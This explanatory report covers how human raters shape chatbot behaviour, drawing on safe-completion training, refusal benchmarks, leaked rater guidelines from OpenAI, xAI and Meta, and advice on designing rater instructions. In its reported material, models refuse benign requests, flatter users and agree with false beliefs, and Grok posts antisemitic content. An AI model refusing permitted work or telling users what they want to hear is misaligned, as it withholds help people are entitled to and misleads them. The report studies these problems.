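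### How well safe completions worked

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intention was unclear, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and on malicious prompts they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

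That last gain comes partly from how the scale works. A flat refusal gets 1, general safety information gets 2 and a useful alternative gets at least 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives is bound to score higher than one trained to refuse. OpenAI also decided that alternatives were worth having before anyone compared the answers, though that was a reasonable choice.

The human evaluation provides some independent support. Reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers working independently. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, then chose the more helpful answer and the one that better balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm. OpenAI did not show them its policy, so they used their own ideas of safety.

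| Comparison | Share of answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models' balance between helpfulness and safety. In the controlled comparison, the proportion of answers they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is weaker evidence about the training method because the models differ in many other ways.

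Unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful than those from the other models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the controlled comparison showed a small drop in safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

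People had a smaller part in this training than in InstructGPT's. A language model given the policy generated the example answers, and human reviewers checked the finished models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's rule-based rewards had already moved some safety judgements from people to models.

### Counting unnecessary refusals

Over-refusal remains common on some subjects. *RefusalBench*, a test of biology research prompts, gave the following refusal rates in 2026, counting both direct and indirect refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran 36 prompts five times each under its standard framing and under four alternatives:

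| Model | Standard framing | Range across all five framings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6–87.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0–35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0–31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0–86.7% |

High overall refusal rates could be appropriate if most of the prompts were dangerous, but Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7% of the time on the 12 prompts classed as benign. Those prompts are few and cover one unusually sensitive subject, so they are weak evidence of how often the model refuses ordinary requests. Results for Nova Pro, Mistral and DeepSeek varied widely with framing, so a test that uses only one framing can make a model look far more permissive than another framing would. These figures also don't show that raters' labels caused the refusals, since a company can add separate filters.

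Measured refusal rates also depend on how a test recognises a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusal phrases and counts a close match as a refusal, whatever follows. By this count, Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 difficult but harmless prompts and a research model called SafeMoE-XL refused 1.86%, a difference of about five prompts.

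This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it can miss the problem Anthropic had in 2022, because a model that answers every complaint with advice to see a therapist may never use a standard refusal phrase. It can also count a useful safe completion as a refusal. In OpenAI's firework example, GPT-5 began by apologising and saying what it couldn't help with, then suggested relevant standards and offered to draw up a checklist for suppliers. A rater who scores refusal and usefulness separately can record that the model withheld the dangerous details and still helped the user.

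Researchers are also studying what a refusal should contain. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the parts of the refusals used in safety training, including the statement of refusal and the reason for it, to reduce false refusals. These changes barely affected scores on six tests of general ability, so developers can probably change how refusals are worded without making the model worse at other tasks.

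## Asking raters to judge tone, opinions and personality

Two answers can contain the same facts and advice but differ in manner. One gets straight to the point, while the other opens with a compliment and includes a few emojis and a claim to know how the user feels. Raters can't look up which is better, so the developer has to tell them what it wants or accept the raters' own taste.

Developers have published little of what they tell raters about judging tone, opinions and personality. Most of what is known comes from guidelines that OpenAI released in 2023 and from documents leaked to journalists in 2025 and 2026. These show what a company wanted at the time, but not what its models learned. OpenAI wrote in the first draft of its public behaviour guidelines, the *Model Spec* (2024), that it intended data labelers to use the document, and acknowledged in a 2025 version that its production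 models did not yet fully reflect it.

### How Project Lily works

The most detailed leak concerns Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described the project for the news site 404 Media after seeing instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the rating system. The task has three stages:

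1. The contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. Some tasks also show a "user memories summary", with information about what the user has asked before and sometimes where they live.
2. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of responses generated by ChatGPT.

Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, adds that the summary is one sentence long and that there are four responses. Contractors have to identify at least three points that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI expects. They then score each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify their choice in writing.

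The summary and the written reasons help OpenAI interpret surprising scores. If a contractor gives a good answer a low score, a supervisor can see whether the contractor misunderstood the request or disliked the reply.

### What the contractors look for

In one guide, OpenAI describes an excellent response as helpful and accurate, with a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other criteria are more specific. This table combines Cox's account with details from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*:

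| Trait | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Warmth | An appropriate amount, without a patronising tone |
| Flattery | Less sycophancy, meaning less flattery and automatic agreement |
| Emojis | No overuse |
| Stock phrasing | No overuse of "AI-speak" |
| Claims to human experience | None. "I found some information" is acceptable, but "I know what that's like" is not |

IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* also lists more restrained, professional language among the aims.

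Suppose a user complains that a third loaf of sourdough has come out flat and asks what went wrong. The first reply praises the user's dedication, adds three bread emojis and says "as a baker, I've been there". The second only lists four likely causes. The third says that three flat loaves must be frustrating, then explains how to test whether the starter is still active. By OpenAI's criteria, the third reply should score highest if its advice is sound. The first breaks the rule against claiming human experience, and the second may not be warm enough. Two contractors who notice the same faults could still reasonably give different scores.

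OpenAI's description of an excellent response includes accuracy, but Tom's Hardware reports that contractors flag only obvious factual errors, and infers that other teams probably check facts more thoroughly. Contractors can notice a missing source without knowing whether a claim is true, and Punto Informatico says they pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources.

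This division of labour is sensible if OpenAI has separate accuracy ratings. But if it trained a model on the Project Lily scores alone, a pleasant answer with a hidden mistake could get a 6 or 7.

### What the workers say

The documents establish the aims and the procedure, but accounts of what the work is like come from the people doing it. One reviewer called it "very rote" and said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The reviewer reported earning more than $50 an hour.

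That is one worker's account, and the seriousness of the contradictions is hard to judge without the successive versions of the guidelines. Some may only be competing aims. A contractor told to reward both warmth and restraint could find the instructions contradictory when the person who wrote them wanted a little of each. Frequent changes could also be a reasonable response to new faults in the model.

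Changes to the guidelines still cause a problem if the developer combines old and new labels. Suppose contractors compare replies that differ only in their emojis. Under the first version of the guidelines, they prefer the reply with emojis 60% of the time. The developer then tells them to discourage emojis, and the figure falls to 20%. If the dataset contains equal numbers of old and new labels, the reply with emojis wins 40% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to all the labels would score that reply 0.41 points lower than the one without emojis, whereas a model fitted only to the new labels would score it 1.39 points lower. The developer can avoid this by recording which version each contractor used and dropping or relabelling the older data.

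Some contractors may not be using their own judgement. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI contractors had lost work for using AI to do their tasks. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the evidence included internal rules against AI tools and interviews with three contractors, two of whom said people had been removed for breaking those rules. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

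These accounts cover several projects and don't show how common the behaviour is in Project Lily. Random choices would mostly weaken the labels. If a tenth of choices were random, a true preference of 80% would appear as 77%. Using a chatbot could do more damage to judgements of style, because its preferences would be consistent. A contractor who asks a chatbot which reply sounds natural may reward the phrasing that OpenAI wants to remove.

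### Whether the ratings could change each trait

The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the leaked material doesn't identify the model that Project Lily trains. Outsiders therefore can't compare that model before and after the ratings, but earlier research makes some of the effects more believable than others.

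Human judgements of tone can change a model's tone. Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 comparisons to get good results when training models to write cheerful or descriptive stories. But their models learned one style at a time, while Project Lily's contractors judge several traits at once and give a single score for all of them.

Emoji use is probably the easiest of these traits to change. Contractors can see emojis immediately, and a reward model can learn to recognise them from relatively few examples. Anyone with enough transcripts could also count them before and after an update, but a fall in the count wouldn't prove that the ratings caused it. OpenAI could get a similar result by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave.

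Ratings could plausibly affect stock phrasing too, but this depends on the responses that contractors see. If all four replies open with the same stock phrase, ranking them doesn't teach the model to avoid it. Scores from 1 to 7 can help, because the contractor can mark down all four. A reward model trained to predict those scores could learn that replies with the phrase do worse than replies to other prompts without it. If OpenAI converted the scores into pairs, this information would be lost. For example, scores of 6, 5, 5 and 2 would produce the same six comparisons as scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1, five with a winner and one tie.

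The evidence is somewhat stronger for claims to human experience. Several of the rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow barred it from claiming a body, feelings or a human life history, and training on raters' judgements made it harder to push into breaking its rules. That result covers all the rules together, so it doesn't show how much these contributed. It does show that raters' judgements of short, specific rules can affect behaviour, and a rule like "don't say you are a chef" is of that kind.

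Flattery is harder for raters to judge. OpenAI had good reason to target it, having withdrawn a GPT-4o update that it called "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*). Contractors have one advantage over users because the compliments aren't addressed to them. When a chatbot calls a business plan brilliant, a contractor asked to look for flattery has less reason to enjoy the praise than the person whose plan it is.

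But the contractor may not know whether the plan is brilliant. Marking down all praise would make the model less encouraging even when the user deserves encouragement. The model could also learn to drop the compliments but keep agreeing with users who are wrong, which is a more harmful kind of sycophancy. A contractor who doesn't know the subject may not realise that a plain "Yes, that's right" is false, and so may not mark it down.

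Warmth is the least clearly defined of the five. How much is appropriate depends on whether the user is grieving or asking for a unit conversion, and perhaps on the user memories summary. Ratings can probably make a model warmer or cooler overall, but it is unknown whether these instructions lead it to adjust its warmth to the situation.

### OpenAI's guidelines on political topics

The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reports that OpenAI published some of its earlier instructions in February 2023, after right-wing commentators accused ChatGPT of liberal bias. The document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, covers inappropriate requests and "culture war" topics, among other things. The blogger Boucher, who examined it at the time, noticed that it was dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. It therefore can't have been written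 in response to the complaints.

On contested subjects, OpenAI wanted the model to describe the views of people and movements rather than "judge one group as good or bad" (quoted in *Fortune* by Kopytoff, 2023). But the model was supposed to write one-sided arguments when users asked for them. For example, if a user wanted an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model should provide it "without qualifiers" (quoted by Boucher). OpenAI made an exception for ideas that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide and slavery. The model could describe historical figures' arguments for them, but not argue for them in its own voice.

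So a reviewer comparing two replies about fossil fuels first had to consider what the user had asked for. If the user had asked whether the world should burn more fossil fuels, the reviewer should prefer the reply that set out several positions. If the user had asked for a persuasive essay in favour, the reviewer should prefer the reply that argued the case, even if the other reply was more balanced.

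In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI explained that the model generalises from reviewers' ratings, whereas Kopytoff described the guidelines as showing how chatbots "are programmed to respond". OpenAI wrote that reviewers should not favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". The company held weekly meetings with reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

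Evidence from that period suggests that the instructions did not make ChatGPT neutral. David Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests around the time of its launch, and 14 classed its answers as left-leaning. Such tests push a model to state opinions, which users don't usually ask it to do, so they may exaggerate the lean in ordinary conversations. They also don't show where the lean came from, which could be the model's original training text, reviewers' own views or guidance on other subjects. OpenAI named reviewers' backgrounds as a potential source of bias and said it was working on a way to share demographic information about them.

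The guidelines may still have made the model more balanced. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train a second version on labels from reviewers who never saw the guidelines. Without that comparison, the claim that telling reviewers to be neutral makes a model neutral is unproven.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

Two years later, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* (2025) described a different approach to some of the same subjects at Elon Musk's company xAI. The article drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In one document, xAI told the data annotators (known as tutors) who were training its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample prompts included questions about whether it is acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and whether it is possible to be racist against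 white people.

*Grok AI*, The Pratt Perspective's summary of the leak, reports that tutors were supposed to treat the answer to the second question as "a hard yes" and to keep the model from raising racism, Islamophobia or antisemitism unless the user did. One worker thought the general idea was to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". The documents are evidence of what xAI asked tutors to do, but the worker was interpreting why.

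The two companies' instructions could produce opposite labels for the same pair of replies. Suppose one reply to the question about white people says yes and gives an example. The other explains that some people define racism as any racial prejudice, while others reserve the word for prejudice backed by social power. A reviewer following OpenAI's 2022 guidelines should probably choose the second reply, because it describes the disagreement without taking a side, while an xAI tutor applying the "hard yes" should choose the first. Because both are following written instructions, their own politics would matter only where the instructions left gaps.

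In July 2025, users complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and it then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI's instructions to raters may have contributed, but xAI had also just changed Grok's system prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) described another not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

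A system prompt can change a model's answers immediately, without new labels or training, so it explains the sudden change better than instructions that tutors had been following for months. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed as well, and the tutors' choices may have made the model more likely to respond to the new prompt in this way. The public evidence doesn't separate the effects of the prompt from those of the training. A fair test would give the same system prompt to versions of Grok trained before and after the tutors' work.

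The leaked documents may also have gone out of date quickly. xAI later laid off at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators but kept hiring specialist tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

### Meta's chatbots and the limits of acceptable behaviour

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked details of Meta's Project Omni, in which contractors at the data-labelling company Alignerr helped train customisable chatbots to message users first and follow up on earlier conversations. The project's guidelines listed better user retention as a goal. Contractors could therefore have been judging a friendly message partly on whether it would bring the user back, even if the user saw only friendliness.

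In August, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a much longer document that set standards for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots. Among other things, it permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

Unlike Project Lily's guides, this second document defined what was acceptable, and Meta noted in it that acceptable outputs were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. A contractor who follows such a standard may accept a response but still choose a better one in every comparison, and training will then make the accepted response less common. A permissive rule has more effect when raters only remove prohibited responses, because anything that passes can remain in the training data.

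Neither leak shows how much the instructions changed Meta's chatbots. The document Reuters reported on shows which behaviour Meta was prepared to allow, but finding out how often the chatbots behaved that way requires testing them.

### Warmth can make a model less accurate

Changing a model's manner may also change things that nobody asked raters to judge. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT more personality options in November 2025, a spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). The company claimed it could train and test the two separately, and so make the model friendlier without making it more agreeable or less accurate.

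Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues give reason for caution in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They used a language model to rewrite ordinary chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models of different sizes on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual questions, medical knowledge and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. For example, if someone writes that they feel awful today and think antibiotics will cure their flu, a model trained to sound caring may avoid correcting them because they are already upset.

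Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers also trained models on colder versions of the replies. The cold models did not show the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that the warmth was responsible. The warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer who checked only those tests could easily miss the problem.

The result doesn't show that OpenAI's claim is false. The researchers trained for warmth without also protecting accuracy, whereas a company can include training examples in which the best reply is kind and still corrects the user. Given the result, though, a company making this claim should publish tests of the finished model, including tests with distressed users who are wrong.

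The models learned by imitating rewritten examples, and no rater chose between two replies, so the study also doesn't directly test instructions to raters. Raters could limit the damage or add to it, depending on how often they noticed the mistakes in warm answers.

A more direct experiment would give two groups of raters the same pairs of replies and ask only one group to reward warmth. Researchers could then train a model on each group's labels and count each model's mistakes. If some raters in both groups also had the correct answers, they could also test whether checking facts is enough to keep a friendly model accurate.

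## Writing the instructions and running the raters

Rater instructions always need some changes, as Project Lily's did, because nobody can foresee every pair of answers raters will judge. But a developer can find many gaps cheaply by trying the instructions on a small sample before paying for thousands of labels.

### From first draft to daily checks

A sensible order of work is:

1. Draft the instructions, starting with what the labels are for.
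2. Label a sample yourself. At least two of the people who set the standard should label the same 100 or so pairs without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the standard itself is unsettled.
3. Pilot the draft with a few raters who had no part in writing it.
4. Read the pairs they disagreed on and ask each rater for a reason.
5. Revise the instructions and pilot them again on new pairs, because raters will remember the old ones.
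6. Train the full group on practice pairs, showing the intended choice and the reason for it after each one.
7. Test every rater on unseen pairs before using their labels.
8. Monitor the work with checks mixed into it, and record which version of the instructions each rater used.

OpenAI's second summarisation project took most of these steps, but the researchers changed too many other things to show which steps were worth the effort. Bai and colleagues deliberately did less, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one they had checked more closely.

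If the developer wants raters' own opinions, coaching them towards an intended choice would spoil the data, so the pilot should test only whether they understand the question.

### What the document needs

Suppose a garden centre wants raters to compare answers from an assistant that advises customers about plants. This table shows what its instructions should include, with invented wording:

| Part | Example |
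|---|---|
| Purpose | "Choose the answer that would better help a beginner keep the plant healthy." |
| Definitions | "An answer is accurate if its claims match the plant's reference page." |
| Order of priorities | "Danger to people or pets comes first, then accuracy, then usefulness, then tone." |
| Borderline case | "A customer with a cat asks about lilies. A gives a full watering plan. B is brief but warns that lilies can kill cats. Choose B." |
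| When to tie | "You would be equally happy to send either answer." |
| When to skip | "You can't read the language of the question." |
| When to escalate | "Someone may be in danger, or two of these rules conflict." |

Borderline cases deserve the most work in the instructions. A short definition may do little by itself, as Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, gave raters a definition of hate speech, examples of it, and a tweet that quoted a football team's racist name to attack it. Their instructions explained that the tweet was not hate speech because its author was objecting to racism. A rater who had seen only clear examples might have decided that any tweet containing a slur was hate speech.

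### A pilot with invented numbers

Two raters use the garden centre's first draft of the instructions to judge the same 200 pairs. At this stage they have to pick a winner for every pair. All the numbers in this pilot are invented.

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 75 | 25 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 25 | 75 |

They agree on 150 pairs, or 75%. Each rater picks A half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adjusting for chance as in the comparison of OpenAI's two summarisation projects gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If both raters had picked A on 80% of pairs and still agreed on 75%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.22.

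Kappa doesn't explain why the raters disagreed, so the researchers read all 50 disputed pairs:

| Cause of the disagreement | Pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One answer was thorough and the other brief | 22 | Add a rule: prefer the brief answer unless it omits something the customer needs |
| Only one rater noticed a factual error | 13 | Supply the reference page and tell raters to check doses and plant names |
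| The answers were almost the same | 10 | Allow ties |
| A rater misread the question | 5 | Show the question again beside the answers |

Nearly half of the disagreements came from one missing rule. Hiring more careful raters wouldn't have helped with those.

The raters then use the revised instructions on 200 new pairs. They agree on 84%, and each picks A 45% of the time, B 45% and a tie 10%. Chance agreement is now 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.1² = 0.415, which gives a kappa of 0.73. The improvement is probably real, but with only 200 pairs, the true rise in agreement could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Both raters have also had practice, and may remember explanations that aren't in the document. Giving the document to a new rater is a better test of whether it works by itself.

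### From agreement to accuracy

If every pair has a right answer, agreement also gives a rough idea of how often raters find it. Suppose two raters are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Raters who do better than chance and agree on 75% of pairs are therefore right about 85% of the time. Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 75%. Taking the majority choice of three such raters would raise accuracy to about 85%, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake.

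Raters' errors are often not independent, though. Suppose a confident tone leads every rater to the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs, and they err independently on the rest. Two raters could still agree on 75% of all pairs while each is right on only 64%. Adding more raters could not raise the accuracy of a majority vote above 80%.

The 63% figure is also how often Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers. It implies that the crowdworkers were about 75% accurate only if the researchers made just as many mistakes. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time, and a majority vote of three crowdworkers would be right about 69% of the time.

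Bai and colleagues called the agreement between their crowdworkers and researchers poor compared with OpenAI's projects. They suspected that the roughly 320 pairs were unrepresentative, because their reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. But they had also removed the comparisons in which crowdworkers expressed the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training on many labels averages out some individual mistakes.

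Published agreement rates can't be ranked without considering what the raters were judging. Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement at Anthropic corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 if both sides picked each response equally often, compared with 0.54 in OpenAI's second summarisation project. But OpenAI's raters judged short summaries with the source in front of them, while Anthropic's judged open-ended conversations. Röttger and colleagues' 93.7% agreement was on a yes/no question.

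Even kappa doesn't make these figures fully comparable, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for how hard the pairs are or which ones the researchers discarded. A developer learns more by comparing its own raters' judgments with its researchers' on the same pairs, and repeating the comparison after each revision of the instructions.

### What the question asks people to judge

A rater can judge an action by how it turned out or by whether it was a good decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a poor decision. Two raters who want the same things could therefore disagree about an agent that bought a winning ticket.

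The researchers tested whether they could steer people towards one way of judging, using a simple grid game rather than chat. Participants learned the game's scoring rules and then compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle. In one version, each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50.

Suppose one path makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first path has earned 2 points more so far. But the vehicle now needs six extra moves to reach the destination, so it will finish 4 points behind. Putting these gaps into the Bradley–Terry formula gives opposite predictions:

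- If people judge by points earned so far, they should prefer the first path 88% of the time.
- If they judge by how good the decisions were, they should prefer the second 98% of the time.

A developer who assumes the wrong way of judging will learn the wrong reward from people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's choices closer to each assumption:

| Change | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards good decisions |
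|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No clear shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift | No clear shift |

In the first experiment, displaying the numbers changed people's choices even though the researchers did not tell them to use the numbers. A real developer usually couldn't display them, because they come from the reward it is trying to learn. Training is more practical, but people who had learned to judge decisions in one game didn't clearly apply the method in another. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points, and the researchers suspect that the training tired them. People in the comparison group were also judging largely by decisions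 already, which left less room for improvement.

The test of wording used "Which path do you prefer?" as its neutral question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made choices depend slightly more on points earned. Asking which showed "better decision-making" made no statistically clear difference. In a further experiment, the map had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the decisions.

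In most of the experiments, a program also reached near-perfect play more often with rewards fitted to the altered choices, even in some where the choices had barely changed. The main exception was training people to count points, which made the learned reward worse when the program used their choices from the same game. The researchers judged these results from graphs without a significance test, and most groups had only nine or ten people.

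The ways of judging that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared are largely the same for a single chatbot answer. Their results matter more for agents that take many steps, where a reckless decision can turn out well by luck. The results also give developers a reason to pilot the wording of the question, because a phrase that seems clear to its author can influence raters in unexpected ways.

### Five versions of one screen

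Layout can change labels even when the definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues asked 917 people in the United States to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. Three people labelled each tweet in each version, and all versions used the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
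| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design. It also produced the fewest labels in both categories. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made them look harder for differences. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and wished they had also tested a version with the options in reverse order.

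The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, on each set of labels. For offensive language, models trained on the four multi-screen versions made similar predictions, with chance-adjusted agreement of 0.86 to 0.90. Their agreement with the model trained on single-screen labels was only 0.68 to 0.75. So the layout affected the trained models as well as the labels, although all the raters had read the same definitions and labelled the same tweets.

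Without a correct set of labels to compare them with, the study couldn't establish which version was best. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in one project, so that the data doesn't depend entirely on one of them. The study covers yes/no labels on English tweets, not choices between chatbot answers. But a developer who asks raters about accuracy, safety and overall quality on one screen makes a similar design choice, and can test it in the same way during the pilot.

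### Gold items

Once the work begins, gold items can show whether raters are paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item needs an answer that is certain and should look like the rest of the work. A wrong answer reveals little if reasonable people would split evenly on the item. A careless rater can spot an item such as "Please select the first option" and concentrate just long enough to pass.

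An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared instructions of that kind with gold items made from real comparisons. People who got every gold item right did better on the remaining work than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider when the gold items were made from real comparisons.

They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items. A simple calculation shows why a handful isn't enough. Suppose an attentive rater gets 95% of gold items right, and the pass mark is 80%. The table gives each rater's chance of passing:

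| Rater | 10 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 99% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Guesses half the time | 45% | 32% | 6% |
| Always guesses | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Ten gold items catch most people who always guess, but it takes many more to catch someone who guesses half the time. Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that if a company pays a bonus for passing, a self-interested rater will do little more than the pass mark requires. Adding gold items still helps, but more slowly than it would if effort were fixed. The company's loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 25 to 100 would cut that loss by a little under 60%.

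To find gold items in bulk, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They suggest having experts check the selection, which is important because a reward model can be confidently wrong. Bai and colleagues' model, for example, strongly preferred an answer with wrong figures about American elections. An unchecked gold set could penalise raters who notice such mistakes.

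A rater's falling score on gold items is a warning sign, and so is a perfect score from someone who disagrees with the other raters on ordinary items. That person may have learned to recognise the gold items, or raters may be sharing the answers. If many good raters miss the same gold item, its intended answer is probably wrong.

### Which answer comes first

The software should randomise which answer appears on the left. Suppose a rater judges 80% of pairs on merit and picks the left-hand answer in the other 20%, where the choice is difficult. If a new model is no better than the old one but its answers always appear on the left, it will win 60% of comparisons. Randomising the positions lowers that to 50%, although a fifth of the labels still reflect position rather than quality.

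Counting how often each rater picks the left-hand answer can reveal a habit of favouring one side. Over 200 randomised pairs, a rater without this habit should pick the left-hand answer between about 43% and 57% of the time. A more direct check is to show a few pairs twice, days apart, with the answers swapped the second time.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after a question about offensive language. If raters answer several questions about each response, the developer can vary the order between raters and compare the results.

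### Tiredness, pay and time pressure

In two of Kern and colleagues' versions of the labeling task, people went through up to 50 tweets for one label and then saw the same tweets again for the other. People applied the label that came second less often than the group that had started with it. The researchers suspect fatigue but did not test for it, and seeing the tweets again could have had the same effect.

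Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise the possibility that shared strain pushes many raters in the same direction, which would be a bigger problem than tiredness making them careless in different ways. Suppose rested raters have no preference between brief and detailed answers, but tired raters choose the brief one 70% of the time. If 40% of labels come from tired raters, brief answers will win 58% of comparisons, however many labels the developer buys. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum could then make 96% of the model's answers brief. The raters might also agree with one another more than before, so the usual checks could miss the problem.

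Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate disturbing content, not from people who compare ordinary chatbot answers, though some workers may move between the two. A developer can look for the effect by showing raters the same pairs early and late in a shift. If their choices change in a consistent direction, shorter sessions and more varied work are worth trying.

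How raters are paid can affect how much care they take. If a comparison pays $1.50, a rater who spends six minutes on it earns $15 an hour, and one who skims it in two minutes earns $45. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, while workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster. The researchers also kept in touch with their regular workers through Slack and email. When workers pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, which reduced what they could earn, the researchers raised the pay.

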